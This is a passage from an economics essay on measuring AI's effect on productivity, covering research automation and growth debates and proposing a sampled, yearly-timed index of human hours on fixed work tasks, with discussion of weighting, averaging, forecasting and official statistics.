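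In the slow projection, growth is also nearly the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task, so we couldn't tell from growth figures which of these futures we were in. Repeated measurements of which tasks still take human hours would be more informative, because they relate directly to the automation rate.

### If AI does the research

The strongest reason to expect a much larger gain than Hulten's sum implies is that AI could automate research. Suppose research takes 3 percent of an economy's spending and AI halves its cost. Hulten's sum gives a one-time gain of 1.5 percent. But firms might use the saving to do twice as much research. Total factor productivity has grown by 1.2 percent a year since 1950. If all of that growth came from ideas, and twice the research produces twice the ideas, growth would rise to 2.4 percent a year. After ten years, productivity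 would be more than 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening.

This simple version is too optimistic, because ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, permanently doubling research speeds up progress at first but eventually leaves the stock of ideas only about 26 percent larger than it would have been. That figure excludes feedback, which could make the gain larger. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more of the research, and the research produces more ideas. Many researchers, including Tom Davidson in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, have argued that this loop could cause explosive growth.

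Jones and Tonetti include the loop in both of their projections and still get a slow acceleration, because research has weak links too. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. But the abstract of the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

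In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, which would double the economy about every two and a half years. The fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that the post discusses reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

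Past automation is a weak guide here. Machines that threshed grain or welded cars could not automate the next task, so someone had to invent another machine for it. An AI system that can do research might remove its own bottlenecks, in which case the historical rate of automation would be much too low an estimate. But some delays, such as waiting for a drug trial's results or building a factory, have little to do with intelligence. The agents in METR's NanoGPT study made real but small improvements, although stronger models have appeared since. Hulten's sum is a reasonable guide to what AI saves on today's tasks, but it gives research a weight of a few percent. If AI research starts to speed up its own progress, that weight will be too low by a very large factor.

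## How would an index of task hours be built, and what could it forecast?

Hulten's sum requires a weight and a saving for every task, and economists have so far estimated both from exposure ratings, small experiments and chat logs. An index of task hours would measure both directly. It would start at 100 in a base year and then show how much human work the same list of tasks takes each year.

### Drawing the sample

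Someone choosing the tasks for such an index could make it fall quickly by including mostly translation and coding, or keep it flat by including mostly work like haircuts. Drawing tasks at random from a list of all work prevents this. For the United States, the nearest thing to such a list is O\*NET, the government database that Anthropic matched to its conversations. It has 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, according to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). That study kept only the 2,131 tasks that people do on a computer more than once a month. This suited a study of AI agents, but an index built on those tasks would leave out almost nine tenths of the list and greatly exaggerate the fall in human work.

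If researchers draw tasks with probability proportional to the hours people spend on them, a plain average of the results weights each task correctly. But the sample has to be large. Suppose the yearly change in hours has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across tasks. The average for a sample of 400 tasks then has a standard error of 20/√400, or 1 point. The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports that the share of American work hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.6 percent in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A 400-task index would probably miss a change of 0.6 points. To reduce the error, researchers could draw extra tasks from office work, where hours are changing most, and give each of them less weight.

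O\*NET's entries, such as writing fiction or nonfiction prose, are too broad to time. A fixed task has to be a particular piece of work. Researchers could ask randomly chosen workers for the last piece of work they finished, remove confidential details, and write a specification and a pass mark for it.

### Timing the tasks every year

Each year, workers would do the sampled tasks with whatever tools their employers give them. Timing would continue until a reviewer accepts the result, and the record would include the reviewer's time, failed attempts and any hours shifted to the people who receive the work. It would also include the money spent on AI and other purchases, because otherwise the record for the port of Bun would show only Sumner's time.

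Timing one enthusiastic user per task would overstate the average time AI saves. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a national survey that people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. If 40 percent of workers use AI for a task and it halves their time, the average time falls by only 20 percent. The sample of workers therefore matters as much as the sample of tasks. With 400 tasks of three hours each, ten workers per task and pay of $60 an hour, the timing would cost $720,000 a year, excluding reviewers' pay.

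Some tasks will become obsolete. To replace one, researchers time the old and new tasks in the same year, then apply later percentage changes in the new task's hours to the old task's figure. Suppose the old task has fallen to 60 percent of its original hours when its replacement takes 5 hours. If the replacement takes 4 hours a year later, the combined figure is 0.60 × 4/5, or 48 percent. This keeps the index from jumping when the tasks change, but it leaves out any hours saved by the switch, just as price indexes left out the savings when households gave up candles.

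Researchers also need a rule for deciding which tasks are new. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) gives a language model each task from a newer occupational list, along with the most similar tasks from an older one. The model labels the task "same" if only the wording differs, and "new" if none of the old tasks matches and the work plausibly emerged or spread between the two lists. People would have to check a sample of these labels, since a reworded task could otherwise enter the index as a new one.

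### Where the weights could come from

The American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day, groups work too coarsely to give the hours for single tasks. O\*NET publishes workers' ratings of how important each task is and how often they do it, though neither measures time. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as important, but they probably spend far longer cutting hair.

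In August 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, published time shares for nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks in 876 occupations. They split the time into two parts:

hours per day on a task = times per day × hours each time

O\*NET's surveys show how often workers do each task. An answer of "hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two, and rarer tasks as fractions. No public source records how long each task takes. When the researchers asked a language model directly, the answers often implied more work than fits into a working week. They instead asked GPT-5.2 which task takes longer in every pair within an occupation and combined the answers into a ranking. They also required the task times to add up to seven hours a day, which leaves an hour for breaks and unlisted work.

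Many sets of task times can fit the same ranking and total. Suppose a clerk answers seven calls a day, updates two records a day and writes one report a week. A call, an update and a report could take 30 minutes, 45 minutes and 10 hours, or 15 minutes, 1 hour and 16¼ hours. Both sets keep the same order and fill a seven-hour day, but calls take half the day in the first and a quarter in the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by requiring a minimum gap between neighboring tasks in the ranking and then making the gap between the longest and shortest tasks as large as possible. In 64 percent of occupations, no solution fitted the whole ranking, so they dropped the requirement for some of the shortest tasks.

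As a check on the ranking, 52 workers in five occupations compared tasks from their own jobs. The correlation between their combined ranking and the estimated one ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about as high as the typical correlation between one worker and the group. This is reasonably good evidence for the order of the tasks, but nobody timed the workers, so the estimated hours remain untested. The method also assumes that how often people do a task is unrelated to how long they take. If faster workers do a task more often, the estimate is too high.

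The choice of task weights can greatly change how exposed to AI an occupation appears. Researchers often call a task *exposed* if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. The usual weighting counts a task that O\*NET labels "supplemental" half as much as a "core" one. By that measure, 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, mostly paperwork, but these tasks take up an estimated 16 percent of their time. For actuaries, weighting by time raises the exposed share from 37 to 89 percent, because they spend most of the day on a few analytical tasks. Switching to time weights replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also weights tasks by time, and adjusts its ratings to match recorded use of Claude.

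An index of the whole economy would weight each task by its share of an occupation's time multiplied by that occupation's share of all hours worked. A task that takes 20 percent of the time in an occupation with 2 percent of all hours gets a weight of 0.4 percent. Researchers could use pay instead of hours, as *The Iceberg Index* (2025) does to estimate the wage value of work that AI could technically perform. An hour of a surgeon's time would then count as much as several hours of a cleaner's. Hours are better for tracking how much human work the economy needs, while pay is better for estimating what the savings are worth.

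Constructing the ranking cost only $250, so updating it is cheap. Updating the list of tasks is harder.

### What occupational lists leave out

Governments compile lists like O\*NET mainly for people looking for work or planning careers. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that the questionnaires behind these lists show workers the tasks already associated with their occupation and let them add others. New work therefore enters a list only after enough people think to add it, so the list probably omits tasks such as checking AI output.

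According to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), O\*NET wasn't designed for comparisons over time, and its surveys are infrequent. O\*NET also assigns each task to a single occupation, so work that almost everyone does, such as answering email, has no entry of its own. Patwardhan and colleagues found 47 catch-all occupations, such as "Teaching Assistants, All Other", with no tasks at all. Unpaid work is missing too, such as a couple writing a will with a chatbot. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by having a sample of workers keep diaries for a week and adding any tasks the list lacks.

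### Three tasks and two averages

Suppose an index has only three tasks, with weights equal to their shares of working hours in the base year.

| Task | Weight | Hours in base year | Hours now | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft a routine contract | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Port a small program | 0.3 | 40 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Provide a week of home care | 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
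| **Total** | **1.0** | | | | **0.313** |

With w for a task's weight, h₀ for its hours in the base year and h for its hours now, the weighted arithmetic mean is

100 × Σ w(h/h₀) = 31.3

and the weighted geometric mean is

100 × Π (h/h₀)ʷ = 100 × 0.167^0.5 × 0.1^0.3 × 1^0.2 = 20.5

where Π means multiplying over all tasks. The arithmetic index has a simple meaning. Work that took 100 hours in the base year now takes about 31, so people could do the old mix of tasks 3.2 times as fast. The geometric index implies a factor of 4.9, which would be right if people kept dividing their time in the old proportions and so produced six times as many contracts and ten times as many ports. As with Anthropic's logarithms, the gap between the two comes from an assumption about what people do with the time they save.

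The two averages move further apart as the time for a task approaches zero. If the time per contract falls from 30 minutes to 3 minutes and then to 18 seconds, the arithmetic index falls from 31.3 to 23.8 to 23.1, and the geometric index falls from 20.5 to 6.5 to 2.0. The last step saves less than three minutes per contract but cuts the geometric index by more than two thirds.

If the contract needs no human time, the arithmetic index is 23. The geometric index is zero, even though the port still takes 4 hours and the care still takes 30, because it multiplies the times together. Setting a minimum time doesn't help much, since the geometric index would be 3.7 with a minimum of one minute and 0.5 with a minimum of one second. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better choice for the main index.

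### The zero floor

Once a task needs no human hours, even an arithmetic index can't register further progress on it. If the AI system became a hundred times cheaper or stopped making rare mistakes, the task's hours would stay at zero. In practice, hours will usually remain slightly above zero. If someone spends ten hours a month supervising software that processes a million invoices, each invoice takes 0.036 seconds of human time, and further changes in that number would be real but unimportant.

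Once a task takes no labor, the cost of an accepted result is the more useful figure, because it can keep falling. Researchers should publish that cost separately and keep the task in the index at zero hours, since removing it would hide a saving that people still benefit from.

The other solution is to move to larger tasks. Once invoices need no human time, an index could track the closing of a company's monthly accounts, and later a full audit. Researchers should start timing these larger tasks while people still do most of the work, because a baseline added later would be a guess, like those for the software ports. They should also decide in advance how large the later tasks will be. If they always replaced an automated task with one that AI still does poorly, the index would stop falling no matter how quickly AI improved.

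### Forecasting AI capability

Task hours should lag behind AI capability, because people can save time only with systems that already exist. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent could complete a larger share of work scenarios in nine occupations than people's recorded use of chatbots covered. Part of this gap comes from timing, because the agent ran on Kimi-k2.5, while the recorded conversations were with ChatGPT models as old as GPT-3.5.

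METR's results are also consistent with a lag. By April 2025 the best model's time horizon was nearly two hours, yet the developers in METR's first trial, from early that year, were slower with AI on tasks of about that length. A single trial can't show how long the lag is. A proper test would use tasks of several lengths and measure the time between a model's horizon first passing each length and the labor hours for those tasks falling in ordinary firms. METR has horizons for models going back to 2019, but nobody has a matching record of task hours.

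Task hours are therefore a poor early signal of what AI will be able to do. They could still help if researchers timed each task twice, once with the tools workers normally use and once with the best tools available. The second time should fall soon after a better model appears. Researchers could then use the difference between the two times to forecast how far ordinary hours could fall if workplaces adopted the best tools.

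### Forecasting adoption

Task hours should fall at about the time people start using AI effectively, somewhat after their employers buy it. The purchase date alone can't predict when hours will fall, since staff may ignore the software or spend months reorganizing around it. The choice of adoption figure also matters. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18 percent of firms in one survey and about 41 percent of individuals in another.

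The best current data come from the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose by about two fifths, from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. The share of hours saved rose by nearly the same proportion over roughly the same period, so the average saving per user hardly changed, even though the models improved a great deal. This suggests that the growth in hours saved came mainly from new users, though early users may also have saved more over time if newcomers saved less and lowered the average. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that respondents estimate how many additional hours they would have needed without AI, the kind of estimate that developers in METR's study got wrong.

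The savings series has only seven quarters, too few to test whether hours fall in the same quarter as adoption rises, or later. Comparing many occupations would work better. Bick and colleagues have adoption rates for individual tasks, so researchers could run this test by timing those tasks. Annual farm records by state would allow a historical test of how closely hours per acre of peanuts followed the spread of combines.

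### Forecasting economy-wide effects

Task hours should change before productivity and employment do. Workers can save time on a report this week, but firms take longer to redesign jobs, and the remaining bottlenecks limit firms' gains. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, Lee (2026) also expects time savings to appear quickly and organizational redesign, retraining and industry-wide changes to come later.

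So far the later effects are hard to find. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares two rounds of a Census Bureau survey. The share of firms reporting no effect on their employment was 94.6 percent in the winter of 2023–24, when about 5 percent of firms used AI, and 95.7 percent two years later, when many more did. These answers are equally consistent with a long delay before employment changes and with an effect that stays small. Computing costs fell for years while productivity growth was slow, so savings in one input don't guarantee that productivity growth will speed up later.

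Past data can test whether task hours improve a forecast. Let g be productivity growth in year t and Δh the change in task hours k years earlier:

gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + c·Δhₜ₋ₖ + error

Researchers would estimate a, b and c from the early part of a long record and predict the rest, then repeat the exercise without the task hours. If the errors are no larger without them, the index does not improve the forecast. The American farm series, which runs to 1986, is the obvious record to use. Researchers would have to predict something broader than farm productivity, such as the movement of workers into other industries, because hours per bushel are the inverse of farm output per hour. Even a successful test would be limited evidence about office work, which AI could change much faster than tractors changed farming.

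### Gaming and false credit

If researchers publish the exact tasks, AI developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and hours on those tasks will fall faster than hours on similar work. Firms that sell AI services could also choose their fastest staff for the test. The simplest protection is to publish the method and a few examples, keep the rest secret, and retire tasks after publishing them. Researchers can also use the secret tasks to measure the problem. If hours fall by 40 percent on the published tasks and by 25 percent on comparable secret ones, about 15 percentage points of the fall probably come from publishing the tasks.

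Researchers can also easily credit AI with savings that have other causes. A law office may draft leases faster because it bought better templates, moved work to a supplier or stopped accepting difficult clients. Counting the same steps on the same case rules out the last two causes, but not the better templates. Researchers can compare offices that adopted AI with offices that didn't. If hours fell from 10 to 6 in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, AI appears to have saved 3 hours rather than 4.

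Even 3 hours may be too many. Lee points out that firms adopt AI where they expect the largest returns, and that labor shortages and rising wages can cause them to invest in it. A short-staffed office might have streamlined its leases even without AI. Randomized trials avoid this problem as long as researchers can still find people willing to work without AI.

### Proposals for official statistics

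The National Academies have suggested, as an aspiration, a regular "task report", similar to the monthly jobs report, on how the tasks done by people and machines are changing. In the nearer term, they recommend adding occasional questions about AI and tasks to existing surveys. The agencies that run these surveys showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they could add questions quickly.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a March survey that covered 11 kinds of task, including writing and coding. About 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of them. Among those who had used it in the past week, 31 percent said it had saved them one to two hours. Workers reported the time saved across all their work, so the answers can't show which task got faster.

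The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which four senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would go further by requiring new questions in five federal surveys, including the American Time Use Survey. The questions would cover which tasks AI affects most and how it changes the time people spend and the quality of their work. The bill provides no extra money for these questions, but it sets aside $7 million over five years for a competition to design tests of what AI can automate. The organizers would have to guard against contaminated training data and tests on which AI systems soon reach the top score. At a hearing in July 2026, two of the sponsors urged their colleagues to support the bill, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The bill doesn't require anyone to time a fixed task, though $7 million would pay for several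 years of the 400-task index.

The bill also calls for yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so about 60 percent of outcomes should fall within these ranges if the forecasters judge their uncertainty well. The Labor Department would score the forecasts against simpler methods, such as extending the past trend. A separate prize competition would cover AI test results, adoption and employment.

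Lee proposes similar contests with shared data, scored by rules that penalize confident mistakes. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance that a standard lease will take less than two hours by next year scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Task hours would suit such contests because forecasts could be scored every year, whereas an eight-year employment forecast made today can't be scored until 2034.
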